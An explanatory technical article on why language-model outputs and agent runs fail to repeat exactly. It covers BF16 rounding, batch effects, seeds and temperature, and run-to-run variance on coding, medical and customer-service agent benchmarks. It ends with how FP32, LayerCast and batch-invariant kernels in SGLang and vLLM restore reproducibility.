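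Hydari and Iqbal supply a short program that demonstrates this. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and gives each copy its own random-number generator with the seed 12345. Each copy then samples 40 tokens at temperature 0.8, choosing each from the 50 most probable candidates. Both copies should write the same 40 tokens on an ordinary processor with matching software versions.

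Yuan and colleagues point out that changing the order of computation can change the sequence of pseudo-random numbers even when the seed stays the same. This makes sampling harder to reproduce on a server. If the server used one generator for all its customers, for example, a single extra request could shift everyone else's draws.

The seed also doesn't affect the scores. PyTorch, a widely used library for running neural networks, has separate controls for seeding random generators and for choosing deterministic versions of numerical operations. If someone sets only the seed, the scores can still vary between runs.

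At temperature 0, the decoder picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, so the seed has no effect. If rounding changes which score is highest, the decoder picks a different token, so temperature 0 doesn't guarantee an exact rerun.

### A near-tie between "know" and "have"

In Yuan and colleagues' example of such a change, a model answered the same question under two configurations of hardware and batch size, using BF16 and greedy decoding. The answers matched until the model reached a point with five leading candidates for the next token. Judging by those candidates, the previous word was probably "I".

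| Token | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second, where "have" is more probable by a hundredth of a percentage point. After that token, the model continues a different text in each configuration.

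"Know" lost a lead of almost six percentage points through a small change in scores. At temperature 1, the gap between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "know" and "have", the gap is $\ln(49.75/43.91) \approx 0.125$ in the first configuration and almost exactly 0 in the second. The other three tokens' scores stay the same distance from that of "have" in both, as far as the published digits show. A fall of about 0.125 in the score for "know" would therefore account for every difference in the table. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, which the percentages alone can't confirm, the two answers diverged because the score for "know" was rounded to the next BF16 number down.

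Sampling with a fixed seed can also give different tokens at the same point. Suppose the decoder samples at temperature 1 and assigns "know" the first interval and "have" the next. In the first configuration, "know" runs from 0 to 0.4975 and "have" from there to 0.9366. In the second, "know" ends at 0.4664 and "have" at 0.9329. If the seed produces a draw of 0.48, the decoder picks "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second, as it would for any draw between 0.4664 and 0.4975. If "have" came first, the tokens would instead differ for draws between 0.4391 and 0.4665.

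Only about 3% of draws fall in that interval, so at this position a sampling decoder with a fixed seed would usually choose the same token under both configurations, while a greedy decoder never would. Greedy decoding is more stable when one token has a clear lead. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the gap between their scores shrinks by 0.125 from 2. The greedy choice doesn't change, but the leading token's probability falls from 0.881 to 0.867, so a sampling decoder picks a different token for 1.4% of draws. In general, the greedy choice can change only at near-ties, whereas a sampled choice has a small chance of changing wherever more than one token has a substantial probability.

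At temperatures between 0 and 1, the effect of rounding lies between its effects at 0 and 1, because the decoder divides the rounding difference by $T$ along with the scores. At $T=0.1$, the shift between "know" and "have" would change the token in about 28% of draws instead of 3%. For the two tokens whose scores are 2 apart, the same shift would almost never change the token. Lowering the temperature therefore makes rounding more likely to change the token at near-ties, but less likely at most other positions.

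Top-p sampling can also magnify a small difference. Suppose $p$ is 0.95 and the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.6000 and 0.3499. They total 0.9499, just below the threshold, so the decoder keeps a third token with probability 0.0400. After rescaling, the first token's interval runs from 0 to 0.606. If rounding raises the second token's probability to 0.3501, the first two tokens pass the threshold, the decoder drops the third, and the first token's interval extends to 0.632. A change of 0.0002 in one probability has moved the boundary by about 0.025, so a draw of 0.62 now selects the first token instead of the second.

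### How far token probabilities move

Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary when the other requests in a question's batch change. They used ten questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ran each setting 50 times. The main experiments covered four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei accelerator, all in BF16. For the ten most probable tokens at each position, they recorded the difference between each token's highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs. They stopped comparing probabilities as soon as any run chose a different token, so that every comparison involved the same context.

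About 90% of these ranges were below 0.01%, and only about 1% reached 5%. But roughly 90% of the recorded tokens had an average probability below 0.1, so most were never serious candidates. Tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more, and these are the ones that matter to the choice.

The softmax function explains the difference. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. With only two candidates, though, the first has probability

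$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}},$$

which traces an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope with respect to the score gap is $p_1(1-p_1)/T$. At temperature 1, a shift of 0.125 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.53, but raises 0.99 only to about 0.991.

The pattern was much the same for every model and accelerator, and for four versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's benchmark results vary more than another's, the likely reason is that it writes longer answers or more often has several probable tokens to choose from. They suggest that the probabilities from a single run might show how fragile it is, with no need to repeat it. This would be especially useful for expensive agent runs, but they did not test it. Their measurements also cover only one GPU at a time and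 one number format.

Fu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues varied different things, which may explain why their results on batch size seem to disagree. At each batch size, the Fu team changed the other questions in the batch, while the Yuan team changed the type and number of GPUs. The Fu team saw more variation as the batch grew from 2 requests to 16, and the Yuan team saw less with larger batches.

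Even a small chance of each token changing makes a long text unlikely to replay exactly. If each token had an independent chance $q$ of changing, a text of $L$ tokens would match with probability $(1-q)^L$. With $q$ at one in a thousand, a 100-token reply would match about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token reply 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning less than once in 10,000 attempts. In practice, the risk varies much more from token to token, since most positions have one obvious continuation and a few are nearly tied.

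### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested how often greedy decoding produces the same text from the same prompt. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

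All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the birthplace begins, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so most of the variety must have arisen later, among the 992. No text made up more than 7.8% of the answers, so a rerun of a randomly chosen answer would have matched it in full less than roughly 8% of the time.

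When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Because the prompt and temperature were the same in both tests, this is strong evidence that the batch caused the variation. The tests covered only one prompt and one model, though, and the figure of 80 has no special significance, since a one-word answer would have had far fewer chances to diverge.

The first split is also minor. Queens is part of New York City, so both texts give Feynman's birthplace correctly, although neither is an exact rerun of the other.

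### Twelve configurations compared

Yuan and colleagues looked at benchmark scores as well as wording. Their 12 configurations combined two types of GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They varied the set-up to imitate the range of machines different people might use to run the same test.

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy figures are in percentage points. Length figures are in tokens, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

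| Model | Accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

(The paper prints some of the zeros as numbers like $5.8 \times 10^{-17}$, which are presumably rounding errors in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

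The spread of 9.15 points is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. Across the six A100 configurations, the same model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, and 13 every time in FP32. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the four models' standard deviations in BF16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is still enough to make two models of similar ability hard to compare.

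The reasoning models' answers varied far more in length, but these models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so the others had less room to vary. Longer answers also give more chances for a near-tie, and Yuan and colleagues found that the reasoning models' two leading tokens were often very close in probability.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether runs match, because replacing "the" with "that" changes the text but may leave the answer correct. This may be why FP16 sometimes shows a larger accuracy spread than BF16. The share of problems on which the texts diverged is a better measure. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, at least one of the 12 texts differed from the others on 99.6% of problems in BF16, with the first split at token 65 on average. In FP16, the texts diverged on 86% of problems, at token 395 on average. In FP32, they diverged on only a few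 per cent of problems (2.2% according to the main text, 5.8% according to the appendix), after more than 1,800 tokens on average. A problem is counted even if only one text differs, so any two configurations would agree more often than these figures suggest.

Even with FP32, the two reasoning models' texts diverged on 24% and 30% of the hardest set of programming problems. A long enough text may still contain a near-tie so close that a rounding difference changes which token is chosen.

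The same team also sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, using the six A100 configurations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each of the 30 AIME problems 16 times. It got 55 of the 480 answers right under every configuration in FP32, and between 45 and 54 right in BF16. Different draws would be unlikely to produce the same total six times, so the seeds were probably the same and so were most of the texts sampled in FP32, even though the temperature was well above 0.

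The reasoning models' scores were less consistent. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had identical scores under greedy decoding, but its sampled scores ranged from 53.1% to 56.3%. This may be because sampling creates some risk of a different token at every uncertain position, and these answers are very long. A change in the order of the random draws could also have had this effect.

Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision adds variance to averages over sampled runs, but the evidence is mixed. With 64 answers per problem, the same reasoning model's average score varied more between configurations in FP32 (a standard deviation of 0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Independent sampling alone could produce either spread. Once rounding has changed a token, the remaining draws apply to a different text, so the result is much like a fresh sample. This prevents an exact rerun but doesn't necessarily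 make an average over many runs less reliable.

They recommend that people who can do many runs use sampling and report the average accuracy and output length with error bars. For those who rely on a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

### Fixed seeds on a commercial service

Some commercial providers let customers set a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, may promise only their best effort at repeatability.

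Researchers tested this by requesting 1,000 responses to one prompt, with identical seeds, from GPT-4o mini, a small model hosted by OpenAI. They merged the responses into a tree. Each node is an opening stretch of text shared by one or more responses, with a branch for each token that follows it. About 95% of the nodes had a single continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more than two. The responses diverged at a small number of points, as one would expect if near-ties cause the differences.

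These percentages overstate how steady the service was. A node that only one response reaches can have only one continuation, so every response that splits off adds a long unbranched tail to the tree and raises the percentage. The percentages also don't measure how many of the 1,000 responses were identical from start to finish.

When the researchers repeated the test on their own machine with Llama-3.1-8B and the serving program vLLM, 99.8% of the nodes had a single continuation. They attribute much of the variation in hosted models to the serving environment, which is consistent with the Feynman experiment. But they changed the model as well as the server, and a model with fewer near-ties between its top tokens would produce fewer forks on any machine.

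## How one changed token alters a whole agent run

In a chat reply, a changed token affects only the text that follows it. An agent acts on what it writes and then reads the result, so a changed token can also lead to a different command, result and next step.

### From "search" to a different patch

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent received the same request to change Django's Paginator class. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and Paginator splits long lists into pages. Both runs used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. The agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

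Until the changed token joins the context, the two runs' scores can differ only through rounding. After that, the model is processing different text in each run. Attention lets every later token draw on the changed one, so later scores can shift far more than they would from rounding. For example, "for the Paginator class" naturally follows "search" but not "check". From this point, the two runs would probably differ even if the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable.

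The difference then changed a tool call. In the first run, the agent assumed it knew which file held the class and searched only that file, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The commands returned different text, which the agent's program added to each run's context. In the first run, the agent had the right file but inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed the task. In the second, it looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

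A few extra tokens in a query can change what an agent is able to do. Hydari and Iqbal compare two database queries, one with the condition `status = 'active'` and the other with `status IN ('active', 'pending')`. Only the second returns pending records, so an agent that runs the first doesn't see them and can't act on them.

A change can also die out. Two different search commands may return the same lines, or the program may ignore the words around a tool call. The rerun is no longer exact, but the agent may still take the same actions to the end.

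The Django pair doesn't prove that "search" made the first run fail. Both agents made many more choices after token 94, and the first might have recovered on another attempt. To test this, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the text, compare the success rates, and measure how much restarts from the same version differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) sets the variation among unchanged reruns as the smallest effect an experimenter should report after changing one step of a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing agents' failures to particular steps, likewise measures how often a replay produces the same action instead of assuming that it will.

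In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose estimating such effects while the agent is still running. They train a neural network on independent runs to predict how far future runs from the current state will diverge. The idea comes from bisimulation metrics in reinforcement learning, under which two states are close if they lead to similar futures.

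### The odds of an exact rerun

The chance of repeating a single reply, calculated earlier, extends to a whole run. Suppose each token the model writes has the same probability $p$ of changing, independently of the others, and the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. If the model writes $n$ tokens, then

$$P(\text{exact rerun}) = (1-p)^n.$$

For a run of 50,000 tokens, a per-token change probability $p$ of 0.0001 gives about a 0.7% chance of an exact rerun, while a $p$ of 0.000001 gives about 95%. A 50% chance requires a $p$ of about 0.000014, or one changed token in every 72,000. An error rate that would be negligible in a short chat can therefore make an exact rerun very unlikely for a long run.

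Real tokens don't behave like this, because changes cluster at near-ties. A more accurate formula gives each position its own probability. Let $h_i$ be the probability that token $i$ changes, given that every earlier token matched. Then

$$P(\text{exact rerun}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-h_i),$$

which doesn't require independence. At most positions $h_i$ is close to zero, and at a few it is large. In the Feynman experiment, for example, all the changes in the first 103 tokens happened at the last of them, which an average rate over those tokens would hide.

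Clustering can greatly change the chance of an exact rerun, even when the average chance of a token changing stays at 0.0001 over 50,000 tokens. If every run has ten near-ties, each with an even chance of changing, and no risk anywhere else, the chance of an exact rerun falls from 0.7% to 0.1%. If instead half of all tasks have no near-ties, and every token in the other half has a 0.0002 chance of changing, about half of all runs repeat exactly, because the tasks without near-ties always do. An average error rate across many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular run will repeat.

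The changes also share a cause, which is how the server batches requests. If it batches them exactly as before, none of the near-ties flips. If a different load changes the batches, several may become likely to flip at once.

*ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect conditions such as expiry times on the data they receive, and it provides some evidence that variation between runs clusters in certain tasks. Its tools use a simulated clock and seeded randomness, and its models run at temperature 0. Most results were bit-identical across three runs, and eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation. Those eight tasks required agents to act under tight time or rate limits.

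### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary from run to run on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that decide whether an agent's patch works. They tested Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that supply an agent's tools and manage its loop. Nano-agent is their own minimal scaffold, and R2E-Gym is a fuller one that DeepSWE-preview's makers used to train it.

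They ran every combination ten times on all 500 problems at each of two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and 0. This produced 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per run. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | Nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
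| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation in any row. It seems to have increased the variation in some, but that may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 also lowered the average score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, a loss of a third or more of the agent's successes.

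A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small, but it can hide a lot of change in individual results. If the agent solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and results on different problems vary independently, the variance of its score on $N$ problems is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

With $N = 500$ and a standard deviation of 0.015, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ must be about 0.11. Two runs disagree on a problem with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so they should disagree on roughly 22% of the problems. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the total because each run solves some problems that the other fails.

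Direct counts are a little lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that two runs of the same agent disagreed on 16% of problems with DeepSeek-V3, 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% with MiniMax-M2.5. When an agent fails most problems, two runs will agree more often simply because both usually fail, so lower disagreement doesn't necessarily mean steadier behaviour.

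Variation of this size makes small improvements hard to detect. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so one of two equally good agents can easily appear 2 or 3 points better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points requires about 9 runs of each agent, and an improvement of 1 point requires 36.

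They also found the first token at which pairs of runs differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at its default temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding delayed the split by a few dozen tokens, but the runs continue for dozens of tool calls.

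This study doesn't show how much of the variation in scores comes from the model's computation and how much from the environment. Bjarnason and colleagues name both as sources, but they didn't run a comparison with fixed tool responses or with batch-invariant kernels. The Django runs split before the agent had called any tool, so a change in the environment can't have caused that split. Many other pairs probably split just as early. The environment could still have affected the runs after they split, since software tests don't always give the same result on the same code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that used three reruns to detect such problems and discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another.

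### Solved once, or solved every time

An average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves half the problems from one that solves every problem half the time. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Suppose an agent attempts a problem $m$ times and succeeds $s$ times. If someone then picks $k$ of those attempts at random, the chances that all of them succeeded, or that all of them failed, are

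$$P(\text{all succeeded}) = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad P(\text{all failed}) = \frac{\binom{m-s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. The estimate of pass^k is the average of the first chance over all problems, and the estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the average of the second. Take a problem that the agent solved in 5 of 10 attempts, with $k=5$. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts, of which one contains only failures and one only successes. The problem therefore counts as 251/252 towards pass@5 and 1/252 towards pass^5. A problem that the agent always solves counts as 1 towards both, and one that it never solves counts as 0 towards both, so only inconsistent results separate the two measures.

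At its default temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% on average, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its pass^5 was more than three quarters of its average solve rate, compared with less than half for DeepSWE-preview.

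The largest gain from retrying was at temperature 0. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained 24.9 points between one attempt and five, from 35.4% to about 60%. If temperature 0 had made runs repeat, retrying would have gained nothing. (The paper's introduction describes these 24.9 points as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.)

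### Runs with tools that never vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, removed the environment as a source of variation by building ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The tools performed actions such as looking up contacts, searching email and creating calendar events. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. Any differences between a model's runs of the same task had to start with the model, its decoder or the server it ran on.

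Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls separately from their arguments. For the order, he counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's. He divided that count by the length of the longer list and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$. For the arguments, he divided the number of settings that two calls share by the number that appear in either. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text score 0.5, because they share two of four settings, with each text counted separately.

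The average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final messages to the user matched word for word in less than 5% of comparisons. So agents usually followed much the same procedure but filled in the details and described the result differently. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered both scores, to 0.79 and 0.52.

About 60% of first differences arose in the first two steps, but many of the tasks need only two or three calls, which leaves few later steps where a first difference could arise.

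When a model used more consistent tool sequences on a task, more of its runs were correct (90.2%, against 61.2% with less consistent sequences). Consistency in the arguments made no clear difference. Part of the link between sequence and correctness comes from the scoring, because a run counted as wrong if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool also changes the sequence. Difficult tasks could also make agents less consistent and less accurate.

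All the runs used temperature 1.0, so the study shows that model inference alone can produce this much variation, but not how much comes from sampling and how much from rounding. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Same Patient, Different Order*. They tested two small open-weight models on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patients' records and files medical orders. The benchmark doesn't carry out the orders, so the records stay the same from run to run. The server also handled one request at a time. Under these conditions, greedy decoding gave identical text in all their checks, so sampling is the likely cause of any differences.

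They ran each of 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures. The table shows how many tasks had any difference among the five runs. The middle column covers only tasks in which the agent filed at least one order.

| Model and temperature | Steps differed | Orders differed | Pass or fail differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 28 of 50 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 49 of 50 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 50 |
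| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 35 of 50 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 50 of 50 | 43 of 43 | 21 of 50 |

Even at a temperature of 0.05, the agents took different steps in more than half of the tasks. In most of these cases, the difference began on the agent's first turn.

Some of the differences would matter in a hospital. On one task, Llama-3.1-8B recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77" in one run and, under a different code, as only 118 in another and only 77 in a third. On 26 of the 43 tasks, it filed an order in some runs and none in others, though ordering nothing can be correct on a few kinds of task. These are weak models that failed most of the tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no case in which an agent passed all five runs while placing orders that differed in substance.

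### Different text, same answer

The table also shows that pass-or-fail results vary less than the steps that lead to them. On 22 of the 43 tasks where Llama's orders differed at temperature 0.7, all five runs failed. A stable score can therefore hide the fact that an agent fails in a different way each time.

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated some single prompts at temperature 0 in batches shared with other requests. Four of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced more than one text in 20 attempts. One prompt, which asked for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, produced three texts that named the same action in different words but differed on the type of shock. A prompt that asked only for a number from a medical note always got the same reply.

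In a larger comparison, Xin and colleagues also tracked final answers in their test of SGLang under changing loads, mentioned earlier for its effect on wording. They ran SGLang with greedy decoding and its standard settings on 1,319 mathematics problems from the GSM8K set. The server handled 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once.

| Model | Text changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
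|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 problems (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 problems (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

Only about one in 24 of Qwen's changed texts came with a changed answer, and about one in 30 of Llama's. Accuracy changed even less, because some answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. For both models, the best and worst loads were 0.3 points apart, or four problems. The load changed the text of most of Qwen's answers, but someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that it made no difference.

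The proportion of GSM8K answers that changed is much smaller than the roughly 22% of coding problems on which two runs would disagree. This fits the idea that the agent loop amplifies small changes, since each GSM8K answer is a single reply with no tools. But the gap may also reflect how easy the mathematics problems are for these models, which solve nearly all of them. When an easy problem can be solved in several ways, a model that switches from one to another usually still reaches the same answer.

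### Are newer agents more consistent?

More capable agents might be expected to behave more consistently, because more tasks are well within their ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors.

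They score consistency for each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the proportion of attempts that succeed, and average over tasks. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. By this measure, consistency was low to modest for every model. Newer models were more accurate, but they weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Their token use also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

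The order of actions seems to vary more here than in Yagubyan's study, perhaps because GAIA tasks are more open-ended than looking up a contact and sending an email. The environment may also contribute, since an agent that browses the web can find different pages on different days. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it, so the results for the newest models probably include variation from ordinary sampling.

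Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use. Another possible explanation is that an agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score. A weak model's score may therefore fall as it improves and starts to solve such tasks in some runs.

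## Making model inference bitwise reproducible

Engineers can reduce the part of this variation that comes from rounding by shrinking the rounding errors until they rarely change a token. To guarantee an exact repeat, they have to make the server add each request's numbers in the same order every time.

Rounding seldom changes any single action, but an agent takes many actions. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 188 queries from a function-calling benchmark, in which changing the batch shape changed two of the calls. If every call independently carried that risk, a run of 31 tool calls, the average in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiment, would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one changed call.

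### Higher precision: FP32 and LayerCast

Running the whole model in FP32 is the simplest way to shrink the errors, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Few companies would accept that in production.

LayerCast, their alternative to full FP32, uses 34% less memory. It stores the model's large weight matrices in BF16 and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It converts each matrix only when the model needs it, so only one matrix at a time takes up the extra space. The conversion adds no error, because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. On the MATH500 problems, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across configurations with LayerCast, whereas nearly all of one reasoning model's answers had diverged in BF16.

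Some nondeterminism remains because LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition. LayerCast may be good enough for getting a stable benchmark score, but it's weaker protection for a long agent run.

### One request at a time

A server could instead fix the order of addition by never batching requests. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this in their medical experiment, and greedy decoding then gave identical text in every check. But this leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused, so the method suits a developer with a private machine better than a company serving customers.

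Even with greedy decoding and no other requests, Qi and colleagues got two or three different texts when they ran one prompt repeatedly through Qwen3-8B on an H100. They traced the problem to the default attention routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries, and all the texts matched once they turned it off. In one case the texts diverged at token 280, where a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and two candidates swapped places. That difference of 0.125 is one BF16 step for numbers of that size, and a shift of the same size would explain the earlier switch from "know" to "have".

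The result is an exception to the claim that a forward pass always repeats on identical inputs. Qi and colleagues don't identify what varies inside the routine, so we can't tell whether thread scheduling was the cause. Someone who needs exact repeats should test the particular machine before relying on it.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab still batches requests, but it rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition within a request no longer depends on the batch. The rounding errors are now identical every time, though they are still as large as is normal for BF16.

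Normalisation is the easiest operation to make reproducible. The kernel never splits a row across cores, even when the batch is so small that some cores sit idle. The lab considers the idle cores tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

For matrix multiplication, it compiles one kernel configuration, with one tile size and one tensor-core instruction, and uses it for every batch size. The kernel never divides a sum between cores. In the lab's measurements, it ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. PyTorch's switch for deterministic algorithms does not replace this kernel. As Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the switch raises an error if an operation has no deterministic version, but an operation that is deterministic from run to run can still give different results when the batch size changes.

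Attention needs two changes. First, the server writes the new tokens' keys and values into the cache before the kernel starts, so the kernel processes old and new tokens as one sequence. The 128 tokens in the earlier example then always fill four blocks of 32, whether or not 80 of them were already cached.

The second change applies to long contexts, where the kernel has to divide the cache between cores to be fast. A standard kernel might cut a 1,000-token cache into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so it cuts the same cache into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

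The pieces need a fixed size, because fixing their number at four can still change how a token's sum is grouped. When the model writes token 1,000 by itself, four equal pieces end at tokens 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If the server later processes the same text as part of a 1,200-token prompt, they end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, so the sum for token 1,000 is grouped differently. With pieces of 256 tokens, the boundaries before token 1,000 fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases. A developer needs this consistent grouping when resuming an agent from a stored transcript.

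These kernels made the thousand answers about Richard Feynman identical. To get a first estimate of the slowdown, the lab generated 1,000 replies of roughly 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the standard time.

Others have measured larger losses. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's matrix-multiplication kernel reached at most 194 trillion operations per second on their GPU, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library. That is a loss of 63%, while the lab had found 20%. The lab tested different matrices, which probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that generating one token for each of 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 milliseconds without them.

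Some loss of speed is hard to avoid, because the fastest way to divide the sums depends on the batch size, and a batch-invariant kernel has to use the same method for every size.

### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM both offer the approach as an optional mode. According to Xin and colleagues, each mode uses one conservative kernel per operation. It never splits attention, always runs the all-reduce as a tree, and uses a single fixed configuration for mixture-of-experts layers. Both modes passed every batch-invariance test that the standard versions failed.

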